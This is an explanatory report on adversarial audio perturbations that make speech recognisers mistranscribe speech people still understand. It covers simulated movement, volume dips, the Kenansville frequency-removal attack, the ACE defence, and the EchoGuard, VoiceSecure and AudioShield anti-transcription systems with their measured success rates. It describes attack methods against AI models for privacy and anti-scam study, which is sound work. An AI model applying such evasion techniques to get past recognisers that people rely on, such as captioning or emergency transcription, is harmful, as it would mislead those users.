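A designer might exaggerate the talker's movement to cause more errors. We can infer from the acoustics where this would start to sound odd, but the directivity studies did not test what listeners would accept.

One limit is how fast the delay and level can plausibly change. If the delay grows by one millisecond over 50 milliseconds, the pitch drops by 2%, about a third of a semitone, as if the talker were moving away at nearly seven metres a second. If the level falls by 6 dB in the same time, it sounds more like a dropout than the talker turning.

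The size of the change also has to fit its cause. In the measurements from Hopkins and colleagues, even a talker facing directly away loses only 5 dB at 250 hertz. Cutting the bass by 20 dB would suggest a hand over the microphone, or a talker ten times further away. In a room, reflections limit the loss. In the earlier example, where the direct sound started 6 dB above the reflections, removing the direct sound altogether would lower the total by only 7 dB. A program that turns down a finished recording lowers the voice and its reflections together, which sounds like someone adjusting the volume.

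Whether an apparent change in the talker's direction is believable also depends on the microphone. *Toward a Real-World Technical Test Battery for Remote Microphone Systems*, which concerns microphones that talkers wear for people with hearing aids or implants, notes that a chest microphone loses sensitivity as the talker's head turns. A headset's boom microphone moves with the mouth, so listeners who know that a colleague wears one have no obvious explanation for the voice fading in and out.

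Regular repetition may be the easiest fault to notice, because people move irregularly and stay still for long periods. A voice that dulls and brightens by the same amount every two seconds would sound like an audio effect, similar to an electric organ's rotating loudspeaker, even if each change sounded natural on its own.

### How much movement confuses recognisers

The best figures come from Saini and colleagues, who recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber and placed the recordings in 14 simulated furnished rooms with background noise. They compared talkers who stood still with talkers who moved along a path during the sentence. Across the 15 leading recognisers they tested, movement raised the average word error rate from 10.1% to 11.5% when the noise was faint, from 20.5% to 23.2% when it was moderate, and from 41.3% to 43.5% when it was loud.

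The increase is small but appears in nearly every system at every noise level. Distance, reverberation and noise together have a much larger effect. The same recognisers had an error rate of only 4.4% on the dry recordings, so putting a motionless talker in a room with faint noise added more than four times as many errors as movement then did. Saini and colleagues call this part of the benchmark a beta because they matched the still and moving recordings by noise range rather than individually.

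They had expected movement to do the most harm in loud noise, but it did the most in moderate noise. They tentatively suggest that loud noise hides the effect, while in faint noise the recognisers have little accuracy to lose. In moderate noise, the main remaining difficulty may be the changing balance between direct and reflected sound. If that is right, a program that only varies the level and tone of a dry headset recording leaves out the part of movement that most reduces recognisers' accuracy.

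There is less evidence on talkers who stay in one place but face away. The VOiCES corpus contains speech replayed through loudspeakers in furnished rooms, but the baseline test of a recogniser in *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018) used only recordings in which the loudspeaker lined up with the microphones.

None of these tests used movement designed to cause errors. EchoGuard, the system for preventing conversations from being transcribed, does simulate changes in microphone position, along with reverberation and brief dips in volume. Claburn's June 2025 article about it in The Register gives results only for the three combined. It is unclear whether anyone has measured the effect of simulated movement alone as an adversarial method.

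Changing the talker's direction would probably have only a modest effect. The designer can choose when the talker seems to turn, how far and how fast, and could time a turn to weaken an "s", whose energy is mostly at high frequencies. But a slow turn also affects the sounds on either side, and one quick enough to affect only the "s" would no longer sound like a turn. A believable movement also takes only a few numbers to describe, far fewer than even a short room filter, which limits what the search can try.

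## Brief dips in volume

Calls can lose volume briefly when a packet of data arrives late or a sleeve brushes the microphone. These dips happen much faster than the change in sound when a talker turns away from the microphone, which takes half a second or more. People usually keep talking through them because of two different limits of hearing. Some dips are too short or too shallow to hear. Others are long enough to remove a whole speech sound, but listeners fill it in from context, often without realising it was missing.

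### The smallest dip that people can hear

In the usual test of gap detection, listeners hear two bursts of noise and pick the one that contains a short silence. Moore, in the handbook chapter *Psychoacoustics*, puts the threshold at 2 to 3 milliseconds for noise that covers a wide range of frequencies. For pure tones, it is 6 to 8 milliseconds between 400 and 2,000 hertz and about 18 milliseconds at 100 hertz. Switching a tone off abruptly makes a faint click that could reveal the gap, so the experimenters covered it with background noise.

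A dip that stops short of silence is harder to hear. In the laboratory, people can detect a change of 0.5 to 1 dB in the level of steady wideband noise. Moore adds that in everyday life hardly anyone would notice a change of 1 dB, while 3 dB would be fairly easy to hear. Very brief changes have to be larger to be heard. In an experiment described in the abstracts of the Acoustical Society of America's *ASA 130th Meeting* (1995), listeners' thresholds for changes lasting 10 to 480 milliseconds fell from 13 dB to about 1.5 dB as the changes got longer and covered more frequencies. The listeners could consistently hear only dips more than 500 hertz wide.

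Amplitude modulation is a repeated rise and fall in a sound's level, and researchers measure how deep it must be before people notice it. *Temporal Processing and Speech Perception in Noise by Listeners with Auditory Neuropathy* gives a threshold of −21 dB for people with normal hearing at rates of 2 to 16 cycles a second. At that depth, the amplitude rises and falls by about 9% on either side of its average, which makes the loudest moments 1.5 dB louder than the quietest. For wideband noise, sensitivity stays about the same up to 50 cycles a second and disappears above about 1,000.

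Regular repetition makes gaps easier to hear. Listeners in *80 Hz auditory steady state responses (ASSR) elicited by silent gaps* could detect a single gap in noise when it lasted 2.76 milliseconds on average, and could detect shorter gaps when they came 80 times a second. But a sound that already fluctuates hides further fluctuations at similar rates. Speech rises and falls several times a second with its syllables, so it probably hides slow dips better than steady noise does. Someone following a conversation will also miss dips that they would catch in a laboratory, although none of these experiments measured how much larger the dips could be without being noticed.

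### What a dip does to the recogniser's input

If one second of speech has the same energy throughout, halving its amplitude for 20 milliseconds creates a 6 dB dip. This is the same as adding a perturbation of −0.5x, where x is the speech signal, for a fiftieth of the time. The perturbation's power relative to the speech is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, so the SNR is 10 × log₁₀(1/0.005), or about 23 dB. Complete silence for 20 milliseconds gives a relative power of 0.02 and an SNR of about 17 dB.

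By this measure, the silence is a bigger change than the noise Xie and colleagues added at 20 dB. But their noise ran throughout the recording, while a single dip directly affects only one or two words.

A recogniser that starts a 25-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds will have four or five frames that overlap a 20-millisecond dip, since (25 + 20)/10 = 4.5. Recognisers usually fade each frame in and out before computing its spectrum, so the middle of the frame counts most. If the dip is silent and centred on one frame, then with the fade that Whisper uses, that frame loses about 30 dB, its two neighbours lose 3 dB each, and the outer two lose almost nothing. If the dip is only 6 dB, the middle frame loses about 6 dB and its neighbours lose about 2 dB each.

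A silence of 3 milliseconds, close to the shortest that people can hear in noise, lowers the level of even the most affected frame by less than 2 dB. Someone shifting in their chair causes a larger change in a recogniser's input. Dips that nobody could detect therefore have very little effect, and a dip strong enough to affect recognition will usually be audible to an attentive listener. Whether an audible dip bothers listeners depends on how well they fill in the missing sound.

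### Speech that listeners restore

The best-known demonstration is Warren's *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970). Warren cut 120 milliseconds from a recorded sentence, removing the first "s" in "legislatures" and the edges of the sounds next to it, and spliced in a cough. Of 20 students, 19 said that no speech was missing, and the other named the wrong sound as missing. None of them located the cough correctly, and they were typically off by five speech sounds. A second group of 20 heard a tone instead of the cough, and all of them reported an intact sentence. Colleagues who knew about the cut still heard the "s" as clearly as the real sounds around it.

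When Warren left the gap silent, listeners could tell that a sound was missing and where. In *Speech perception and phonemic restorations*, Warren and Obusek (1971) measured the difference by testing nine groups of 20 students. Each student heard one version of the sentence four times.

| What filled the gap | Said no speech was missing, first hearing | Second hearing | Typical error in placing it, first hearing |
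|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 95% | 70% | 5.5 speech sounds |
| Loud tone | 100% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Loud buzz | 75% | 85% | 3.2 |
| Silence | 65% | 35% | 1.7 |

Over all four hearings, the group with the silent gap gave 24 fully correct answers out of 80, meaning they placed the gap correctly and knew it had replaced a sound. The seven groups with a cough, tone or buzz gave one out of 560. But the silent gap was harder to notice than its reputation suggests. On first hearing, the only one a caller gets, about two-thirds of the students who heard it thought the speech was complete, even though they knew to expect a gap and it lasted six times as long as the dip in the worked example.

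When people say that nothing is missing from a familiar word, they might just be assuming that it was whole. According to *Phonemic restoration in Alzheimer's disease and semantic dementia*, Arthur Samuel later refined the test by playing words in which noise either replaced a speech sound or was added to it. The harder it is for listeners to tell the two versions apart, the more the restored sound resembles a real one.

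The sound that listeners fill in can depend on words or syllables that come later. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* describes an experiment by Warren and Sherman in which noise covered the consonant after "deli" in "delivery" and "deliberation". The consonant people heard depended on whether "ery" or "eration" followed. *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex* used recordings made directly from the brain and found that the auditory cortex reconstructs the missing sound as the speech arrives, which suggests that listeners don't just guess it afterward. It also found that slightly earlier activity in the left frontal cortex predicts which word the person will report.

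People can also cope with many gaps in a row. Miller and Licklider showed in 1950 that listeners understand speech fairly well when silence replaces half of it, over a range of interruption rates. *Phonemic restoration of interrupted locally time-reversed speech* cites a study in which filling gaps of a third of a second with noise as loud as the speech raised the intelligibility of sentences by 15%. Miller and Licklider had found no such gain with lists of isolated words, which lack sentence context.

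### Why noise hides a gap and silence exposes it

Surprisingly, adding noise to the gaps in damaged speech can make it easier to follow, partly because listeners interpret a noisy gap differently from a silent one. When a door slams during a word, the voice may well have continued behind the slam, but if the room goes quiet, the voice must have stopped, because there was no other sound to cover it.

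*Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech* explains that a sound can fill a gap in speech only if it could have masked the missing part, so it has to be at least as loud and cover the right frequencies. Samuel found that noise restored hissing consonants better than a tone did, while a tone worked better for vowels.

Silence also carries information. Warren and Obusek point out that listeners should ignore a cough because it comes from outside the speech, but pauses come from the speaker and help to separate words and identify consonants. A silent cut adds a false ending and a false beginning to the speech. *Effect of Speech Degradation on Top-Down Repair* describes an older proposal by Huggins that noise helps mainly by covering these false edges. The two explanations are compatible, and noise may help in both ways.

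A perturbation can fill the gap with noise, but noise loud enough to stand in for a vowel is loud enough for everyone to hear. One cough in a phone call is plausible and completely hides the loss of a sound, but a cough every two seconds would be implausible. Leaving the gap silent adds nothing to the call, but makes the interruption easier to notice. A partial dip leaves some of the speech, so the listener may have little to restore. The restoration experiments used complete gaps, so they are only indirect evidence about dips of 6 dB.

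### The sound that the dip lands on

The energy a dip removes is a poor guide to how much damage it does. A dip might silence 20 milliseconds of the word "stay", which has a 100-millisecond "s", 60 milliseconds of silence while the tongue blocks the air, a 20-millisecond burst as the "t" is released, and a 200-millisecond vowel. If the vowel has a power of 1, the "s" might have a power of 0.1 and the burst 0.05. These values are illustrative, but vowels are much stronger than most consonants.

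| Where the 20 ms of silence falls | SNR over the word | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| In the vowel | 10 dB | 180 ms of the same vowel |
| In the "s" | 20 dB | 80 ms of the same hiss |
| On the burst of the "t" | 23 dB | None of the burst |
| In the silence before the burst | No change | Everything |

The cut in the vowel removes 20 times as much energy as the cut on the burst, but it leaves most of the vowel intact. The cut on the burst removes the whole burst, which was one of the main signs that the consonant was a "t" and not a "p" or a "k".

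Stop consonants such as "t", "p" and "k" are the hard case because they consist largely of a silence followed by a burst. A dip can erase the burst, and a dip elsewhere can imitate the silence. A short silence between the "s" and the vowel of "say" can make people hear "stay", for the same reason that filling the gap in "stir" with reverberation made Watkins's listeners hear "sir". A dip is therefore most likely to mislead a human listener in the same place where it does the most damage. People can usually work out the right word from the rest of the sentence, and so can a recogniser with a good language model, but context may not be enough for either when the word is a name or a number.

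A program can't aim its volume dips at particular sounds during a live call, so most of them fall on vowels and pauses, where they do the least harm. EchoGuard's transient attenuation has the same constraint.

### Removing the weakest frequencies

Sound can also be removed by frequency instead of by time. The main example is the Kenansville attack, from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019). The name comes from a recogniser's transcription of the words "No Evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. The attack was intended for dissidents whose government automatically transcribes phone calls and searches the text.

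The method splits a stretch of speech into its component frequencies, deletes those weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the sound from the rest. If the recogniser still transcribes the words correctly, the program raises the threshold. If not, it lowers the threshold to restore some sound quality. The attack is black-box and untargeted, and takes at most 15 queries.

Abdullah and colleagues reasoned that recognisers rely on faint components that people ignore. The logarithm in the front end makes this plausible. Suppose a frame has one component at 60 dB and another at 25 dB. The weaker one has about one three-thousandth of the power, so deleting it gives an SNR of 35 dB. But if nothing else lies in its frequency band, the recogniser's input for that band drops from 25 dB to the lowest level it can register.

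The researchers tested the attack on recordings of the 1,000 most common English words, against two Google recognisers, Facebook's Wit, DeepSpeech and an older system called Sphinx. It eventually succeeded on at least 85% of words with every recogniser, at distortion levels where they considered the speech still comprehensible. Their limit was the average squared error introduced by a standard mobile phone codec. Squared error measures the energy of the distortion, not how people hear it. White noise misled a Google recogniser on 35 of 100 words and sounded terrible.

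Altering a single speech sound, 31 milliseconds long on average, could also cause errors in the words after it. The researchers estimated that Wit would get about seven words in ten wrong, and Google's ordinary recogniser two in ten. Vowels were the easiest sounds to attack this way. Short silences do little to a long vowel, but deleting frequencies changes it for its whole length. The researchers also suggested that recognisers had learned the regular peaks in a vowel's spectrum too rigidly.

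The paper also reports that examples made for Google's telephone recogniser had a 42% to 87% chance of working on the other four. But these are estimates based on the average distortion each recogniser needed, not results from playing the same examples to a second recogniser.

To test whether people could still follow the speech, Abdullah and colleagues phoned 61 online workers and asked them to write down a one-minute conversation, parts of which had gone through the attack. Average accuracy was 98% for the unaltered parts and 90% for the altered ones. The researchers called this difference insignificant because its p-value of 0.024 was above the 1% threshold they had chosen beforehand, though it would have been significant at the more usual 5% threshold. People probably understood most of the altered speech, but somewhat less than they did of the unaltered speech. The workers did not say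 whether the altered speech sounded odd.

Later tests were less favourable. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tried the method on seven newer recognisers and clean audiobook recordings. At SNRs above 20 dB it barely raised the error rate, and below 20 dB people could easily hear the damage. They noted that the recordings in the original tests were of lower quality, so the attack may work best on speech that is already hard to recognise. *DistriBlock* (2023) shows the same trade-off for two wav2vec-based recognisers. Their word error rates were 62% and 49% at the strongest setting, a nominal SNR of 10 dB, but only 5% and 11% at 25 dB. Kenansville is now useful mainly as an early demonstration that removing sound can be enough to cause recognition errors.

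### Filling the holes back in

If recognisers fail because some frequencies are empty, then refilling them should help. Wang, Sun and Li (2023), in *Compensating Removed Frequency Components*, built a defence called ACE on this idea. It relies on a side effect of the Fourier transform. When a program analyses a short piece of sound, the energy at each frequency leaks into its neighbours, so the components that survive the attack hold clues to the ones it deleted. ACE estimates the original spectrum F from the damaged spectrum A by adding up shifted and scaled copies:

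F(f) ≈ sum over i of α(i) × A(f − i).

For example, made-up weights of 0.2, 1 and 0.2 would turn a damaged spectrum of 0, 10, 0 into 2, 10, 2. The real weights come from linear regression on pairs of original and damaged recordings. ACE then adds faint random noise to the whole recording. A third part of the program estimates how much the attacker removed and adjusts the weights and the noise to match.

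The main tests removed 85% of the frequency components and used DeepSpeech, a recogniser that was already old and made many mistakes even on unaltered speech.

| Recordings and attack | Unaltered | After the attack | After ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, one speech sound at a time | 21.7% | 59.7% | 31.4% |
| TIMIT, one word at a time | 21.7% | 79.4% | 56.8% |
| VCTK, one speech sound at a time | 48.7% | 89.7% | 57.1% |
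| VCTK, one word at a time | 48.7% | 88.5% | 68.6% |

Measured by word error rate, ACE undid about three-quarters or more of the added errors when the attack had processed each speech sound separately, and between 39% and 50% when it had processed whole words, which blurred the boundaries between sounds.

Noise on its own did nearly as well as the full system in the first row, bringing the error rate down to 32.2%. Random noise contains no information about the deleted speech, so much of the damage must have come from the unnatural emptiness of those frequencies and not from the loss of the speech itself. Simulated echoes hardly helped, because they add no new frequencies. Warren's listeners also did better with noise in a gap than with nothing. The parallel is loose, because they used the rest of the sentence to work out what the noise might be covering, while ACE's noise just makes the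 spectrum look more like ordinary speech.

Consonants were harder to recover than vowels. Before the repair, 74% of the faulty transcripts contained consonant errors and 68% contained vowel errors. Among the transcripts that were still faulty afterwards, 64% contained consonant errors and only 23% contained vowel errors. Consonants are short and quiet, so less of their sound survives for the program to use.

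ACE needs some sound in each stretch of speech, so it can't rebuild a long silence. *Read My Lips* (2026) describes a system that can help by using video. It regenerates missing speech from the talker's lip movements and the words on either side. In two of its published examples, with silences two and ten words long, Whisper transcribed the restored speech correctly, although neither the sound nor the lip movements had been enough alone. Someone who mutes parts of a video call to keep them out of a transcript may therefore need to cover their mouth as well.

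## Systems that keep conversations from being transcribed

Three systems published in 2025 alter a person's voice as they speak, to try to hide the words from software while keeping them clear to the other person on the call. EchoGuard is meant to make automated scam callers mistranscribe what their victims say. VoiceSecure and AudioShield are for people whose calls a phone company, a government or a hacker may be collecting and transcribing.

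End-to-end encryption protects a call against interception in transit by letting only the devices on the call decode it. But Nirupam Roy, one of VoiceSecure's two designers, argues in Maryland Today's *New AI Tool Fights Back Against Online Speech Eavesdropping* that encryption is often optional, hard to set up or unused. It also can't protect a call from malware that reads the microphone or from a scammer on the other end of the line.

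### Making a scam caller mishear

Many automated scam callers are chained voice agents, so they rely on a recogniser to transcribe the victim's replies. Scammers can now rent much of the equipment. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* describes p1bot, a $399-a-month service with built-in synthetic voices from ElevenLabs.

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam scenarios. The overall compliance rate was 16.5%, and up to 36% of people said they would or might comply when the caller posed as a relative in distress. People may behave differently on a real call. But the researchers estimate that phone scams lose money with human callers earning US wages and could be profitable with several AI models, so scammers don't need a high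 success rate.

*ASRJam* (Grabovski, Gressel and Mirsky, 2025) proposes a defence that runs on the victim's phone and alters their voice before it reaches the caller. According to Claburn, the researchers chose to attack the speech recogniser because they consider it the weakest part of the scammer's system. If the transcript is wrong, the language model replies to something the victim never said.

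EchoGuard, the algorithm that alters the voice, makes three changes based on the tolerances described in the last three sections. It adds reverberation, imitates a microphone that keeps shifting position ("microphone oscillation"), and briefly weakens or shortens individual sounds ("transient attenuation"). In principle, the changing filter and gain that simulate a moving talker can produce all three with very little delay. The filter would create the echoes and the changing tone, and the gain would create the changing level and the dips.

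Claburn doesn't report how long the echoes last, how fast the microphone seems to move, how deep the dips are or whether the pattern changes during a call. A changing pattern would make listening harder for people, who adapt to a room only while its echoes stay the same.

The researchers compared EchoGuard with three earlier methods: Kenansville, which deletes weak frequencies, and two black-box attacks, AdvDDoS and Kenku. They tested six recognisers (DeepSpeech, wav2vec 2.0, Vosk, Whisper, SpeechBrain and IBM Watson) on recordings of TED talks (Tedlium), company earnings calls (SPGISpeech) and audiobooks (LibriSpeech). EchoGuard had the highest success rate on every recogniser except SpeechBrain, where the others did slightly better. It works without querying the scammer's recogniser, which a victim would have no way to do.

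The team also surveyed an unspecified number of people and concluded that EchoGuard offered the best balance of clarity and pleasantness. This is a modest claim, because the team describes the other three methods as harsh and impractical for conversation. By the earlier definitions, the survey is evidence that EchoGuard's speech is more tolerable than the alternatives, but not that listeners fail to notice the change.

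### One transcript in seven

All four methods did worse against Whisper than against the other recognisers, which the researchers attribute to Whisper's large and often noisy training data. On the audiobook recordings, EchoGuard's success rate against Whisper was 0.14, or about one badly corrupted transcript in seven, though the researchers describe it as one in six.

This result matters most because the scammer chooses the recogniser. Whisper is free to download, so a scammer has little reason to use an older, less accurate program.

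The researchers argue that a few bad transcripts may be enough to derail a scam. If each of the victim's turns has a 14% chance of being transcribed wrongly, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten turns is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%.

But a caller can ask the victim to repeat something. If the repeat also has an independent 14% chance of failing, both attempts fail only about 2% of the time (0.14²), and the chance of at least one unresolved turn in ten falls to 18%. In practice, a surname that a recogniser has misheard once is more likely than most words to be misheard again. If half of the repeats fail, each turn has a 7% chance of staying unresolved, and the figure for ten turns rises to 52%.

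Most turns don't matter much to the scammer. If only two of the ten turns contain something worth stealing, such as a card number and a security code, the chance that EchoGuard corrupts at least one of them is 26%, before the scammer asks the victim to repeat anything. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) reports that AI agents could already retry when a victim gave them faulty information.

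Software will ask for a repeat only if it detects the mistake. *ASR Jammer Human Pleasentness Demo* is an online collection of altered recordings with Whisper's transcripts. In one, Whisper transcribed "scientific arguments" as "science-based gardens", which is obviously wrong and easy to correct from context. In another, it transcribed "a billion people go to bed hungry" as "a billion people got a better family", which is grammatical but loses the point, so a language model might continue without asking for a repeat. The word error rates were 15% and 42%.

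Repeated requests might also help by making the victim suspicious. They would do less to deter the scammer, because an automated caller loses little by giving up and dialing the next number.

Some scam callers may not use a transcript at all. The voice models that Heiding and colleagues tested include OpenAI's voice mode and Llama Full Duplex, which can respond to speech directly. Echoes and dips might confuse these models too, but EchoGuard was tested only on six speech recognisers.

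### Many small changes at the microphone

*For Human Ears Only* (Shahid and Roy, 2025) describes VoiceSecure, an external microphone module that alters speech before sending it to a phone or computer through an audio jack or Bluetooth. Malware on the device can therefore record only the altered voice. The module is designed to hide both the words and the speaker's identity from machines.

Shahid's earlier paper *VoiceSecure* (2024) describes the changes and the findings about hearing behind them.

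| Change | Why listeners might tolerate it |
|---|---|
| Remove some unvoiced sounds, such as a weak "s" | People fill short gaps from context |
| Remove frequencies too faint to hear | They contribute nothing to what people hear |
| Play very short stretches of speech backwards | The order of the speech sounds stays the same |
| Add early echoes | The echoes fuse with the voice |
| Briefly shift the pitch and the resonances of the mouth and throat | Small shifts lasting under 50 milliseconds may go unnoticed |

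Several of these reasons support a weaker claim than the one Shahid makes. The paper calls the echoes imperceptible, but, as with ClearMask, echoes that fuse with the voice can still be perceptible. People can follow speech made of short reversed pieces, but it may not sound normal. Listeners also fill in gaps less convincingly when the gaps are silent.

Each change has settings, such as how long an echo is delayed or how often the pitch shifts. Shahid chose them using a search method called particle swarm optimisation. The program starts with many random combinations of settings and scores each on how well it hides the speaker, how many words a recogniser gets wrong, and how intelligible a formula predicts the speech will be. It then uses the scores to choose better combinations for the next round. The search needs only the machines' outputs, not their parameters.

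Shahid's prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, and processed speech frame by frame. The 2025 version adjusts its perturbations as the person talks. Maryland Today reports that this version uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which adjustments score well.

Shahid and Roy's *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, a guide to reproducing the results, lists the main results as a 52% word error rate, a 33% speaker mismatch rate and 72% intelligibility. The researchers tested Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and DeepSpeech, but the guide recommends DeepSpeech for reproducing the word error rate. DeepSpeech is much older and weaker than the recognisers an eavesdropper could use now, so 52% may overstate the protection.

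Even with a 52% word error rate, the recogniser must have transcribed at least 48% of the spoken words correctly, and possibly more, since some of the errors may be added words. Someone searching an archive for a name needs only one correct mention. If a speaker says a company's name five times and each mention has a 48% chance of being transcribed correctly, the search will find the call 96% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because names are harder to recognise than average words. The speaker-verification program also still matched about two-thirds of the altered recordings to the right person.

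The intelligibility figure is a STOI score of about 0.72, not the share of words that people understood. It is much lower than the scores of the noise-based methods described earlier, though reversed or missing pieces may lower STOI more than they bother a listener.

Shahid and Roy tested the system on people and report in their appendix that the speech stayed clear, but the appendix includes no listener scores. Maryland Today describes the altered conversations as intelligible to humans and "impenetrable to machines", but a recogniser still gets about half the words right.

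### Generating the voice again

AudioShield, the system that Jin and colleagues built for live speech, doesn't filter the voice or add noise to it. It passes the speech through an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the sound into a set of numbers (its latent code) and a decoder generates sound from that code. AudioShield changes the code between the two steps:

x′ = D(E(x) + δ), with no value in δ larger than a limit τ.

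Here x is the original speech, E the encoder, D the decoder and δ the perturbation. The decoder produces a new waveform, so the perturbation changes how the speech sounds and doesn't leave a layer of hiss over the original. The autoencoder comes from VITS, a speech synthesiser. Jin and colleagues chose it over three alternatives for its sound quality, speed and ability to handle voices it hadn't encountered.

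The perturbation is universal, so the computationally intensive search for it is done before any call. The researchers used DeepSpeech2, whose parameters they had, as a substitute for the secret recognisers. They searched for a δ that pushed DeepSpeech2's transcripts of many different recordings towards the same short voice command. A second term in the loss pulled δ towards the latent code of that command spoken aloud.

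The second term was meant to help the perturbation transfer to other recognisers. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of DeepSpeech2 may not affect another recogniser, but most recognisers should respond to features of real speech. Adding the term raised the success rate from about 55% to about 80% on the commercial recognisers from iFLYTEK and Alibaba, and from 74% to 78% on Amazon's. The user needs only a wrong transcript, so it doesn't matter whether the command appears in it.

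In the main test, the researchers fed 2,000 short clips directly into the recognisers and counted a success when at least half the characters were wrong.

| Recogniser | Success rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| Amazon | 77.8% | 82.5% |
| iFLYTEK | 80.1% | 88.8% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Audio | 77.2% | 99.5% |
| MooER | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 85.4% | 96.8% |

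The four commercial services had error rates below 5% on unaltered clips. Qwen-Audio and MooER include large language models, which evidently couldn't reconstruct most of the sentences from context. These results are much stronger evidence of transfer than *SoK* found for the recognisers of 2020.

The perturbation in the main test used one of the three most effective of ten commands, which makes the figures harder to interpret. Across all ten, the success rate on iFLYTEK's recogniser averaged 70.6% and ranged from 55.9% to 81.9%. The average is a better guide to real use, where AudioShield would pick a perturbation at random from a prepared set.

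The researchers also excluded clips for which a recogniser returned nothing or repeated a short string many times. They treated these as recognition failures, although an empty transcript is a complete success for someone who doesn't want to be transcribed. AudioShield produced the fewest such clips on the last three recognisers in the table, so excluding them probably hurt the results of the three rival methods more than its own.

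### How the resynthesised voice sounds

Forty-nine people aged 18 to 30 rated the sound quality of AudioShield's clips at 2.91 out of 5 on average. They rated the three competing methods, which add universal perturbations to the waveform, between 1.16 and 1.56. The listeners also rated unaltered clips, but the paper doesn't report those scores. A program that predicts such ratings gave 3.99 to unaltered speech and 2.45 to AudioShield's clips.

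Most of that loss comes from the perturbation, not the autoencoder. In the researchers' comparison of autoencoders, the same program gave VITS a score of 3.84. Raising the limit τ by a fifth lowered AudioShield's score from 2.45 to 1.72, so there is little room to strengthen the protection.

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee of quality. If the decoder never magnifies a change in the latent code by more than a factor of a, the chance that no output sample changes by more than r is at least

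1 − min(1, a² × τ / r²).

With the limit they used and a = 1, this is zero unless r is above 0.7, where 1 is full scale, the loudest possible sound. The guarantee therefore can't show that the change stays below 70% of full scale. A smaller a would make the guarantee more useful, but even a small change in a waveform can be easy to hear, so the ratings are better evidence.

Those ratings measured speech quality rather than comprehension. Listeners weren't asked to write down the words or say whether the voice still sounded like the same person. A score near 3 means listeners found the speech mediocre, which many callers would tolerate, but it doesn't show how often they would have to ask the speaker to repeat something.

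AudioShield did somewhat better in more realistic tests. The researchers played ten clips through a loudspeaker half a metre from a laptop, which altered the audio and passed it to calling software as if it came from a microphone. The success rate averaged 87.5% across the four commercial services, and people rated the quality 3.12. When the researchers sent speech through a Zoom call, the success rate was 80%, and 36 people rated the quality 3.61.

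The protection varied a lot between speakers and places. Against Qwen-Audio, it worked on 25% of one person's clips in a bedroom and 75% of the same person's clips outdoors. Some of this difference is chance, because there were only ten clips on each of two devices. The speaker would also have no way of knowing which clips had failed.

### Delay and knowledge of the recogniser

| System | Processing during a call | What its designers needed beforehand |
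|---|---|---|
| EchoGuard | Filtering on the user's device | No output from the target recogniser |
| VoiceSecure | Several changes to each short frame | Outputs from some recognisers and speaker-identification programs, to tune the settings |
| AudioShield | Encoding and decoding, with a delay of 409 ms | The parameters of a substitute recogniser |

None of the three systems needs access to the eavesdropper's or scammer's recogniser during a call. This is essential because the user usually doesn't know which recogniser it is.

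AudioShield delays speech by 409 milliseconds, which Jin and colleagues consider acceptable. The rival methods took about 6 milliseconds because they only add a prepared sound, and LiveMask, the filter against voice cloning, took about 30. AudioShield's delay adds to the network's own, so if both people use it, each waits an extra 0.8 seconds to hear a response, which is long enough for them to start talking over each other.

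Some of VoiceSecure's changes also impose a minimum delay. A program can't play a stretch of speech backwards until the last sample arrives, so reversing 50 milliseconds of speech delays it by at least 50 milliseconds.

An earlier system, *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2022), avoids delaying the voice by using two seconds of speech to predict a perturbation for the sound that follows. It plays the perturbation into the room at about the volume of ordinary background noise. People in the room hear the speaker immediately, but they also hear the noise.

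The AudioShield and EchoGuard studies used different recordings and may have defined success differently, so their figures for Whisper don't establish that AudioShield is six times as effective. AudioShield's clips were only one to five seconds long. But AudioShield changes the speech much more thoroughly, and its listeners' ratings suggest that the extra protection reduces sound quality.

All three systems protect a call only from software. An eavesdropper who keeps the recording can hire someone to listen to it or wait for a better recogniser. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that AudioShield's transcripts may be incoherent, which could help an eavesdropper pick out calls to examine more closely.

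### Who pays for the protection

On a scam call, EchoGuard's echoes reach only a machine, but on any other call they reach a person who may not have agreed to hear them. Even the young adults with normal hearing who rated AudioShield's sound quality found it mediocre. Older people and people with hearing loss have more trouble with reverberation, so EchoGuard and VoiceSecure could make calls harder for them in particular.

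A more basic problem is that a system that stops an eavesdropper's speech recogniser will usually also stop the one that produces live captions for a deaf colleague. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that AudioShield's speech could disrupt accessibility tools when someone plays it aloud in public, and suggest that the listener wear headphones. This protects bystanders who use those tools, but not a deaf person on the call who needs captions.

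The speaker's device could instead caption the original voice and send the text separately. That text would need encryption, or an eavesdropper could read it. But if both devices can encrypt the captions, they can probably encrypt the call too, which removes much of the reason to use AudioShield.

Errors matter more in emergency calls, where a dispatcher may be trying to make out a street name over background noise and may rely on software to transcribe or translate the call. A phone app could switch itself off for emergency numbers. A separate microphone like VoiceSecure's can't easily do this, because it alters the sound without access to the number dialled, so the user would have to remember to unplug it. The same problem arises with a bank's automated phone line, which has to recognise what customers say.

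Some organisations have good reasons to transcribe calls. Jin and colleagues note that financial firms monitor voice calls to check that staff follow the rules. If a trader used AudioShield on a recorded line, a person could still follow the recording, but automated checks would misread it.

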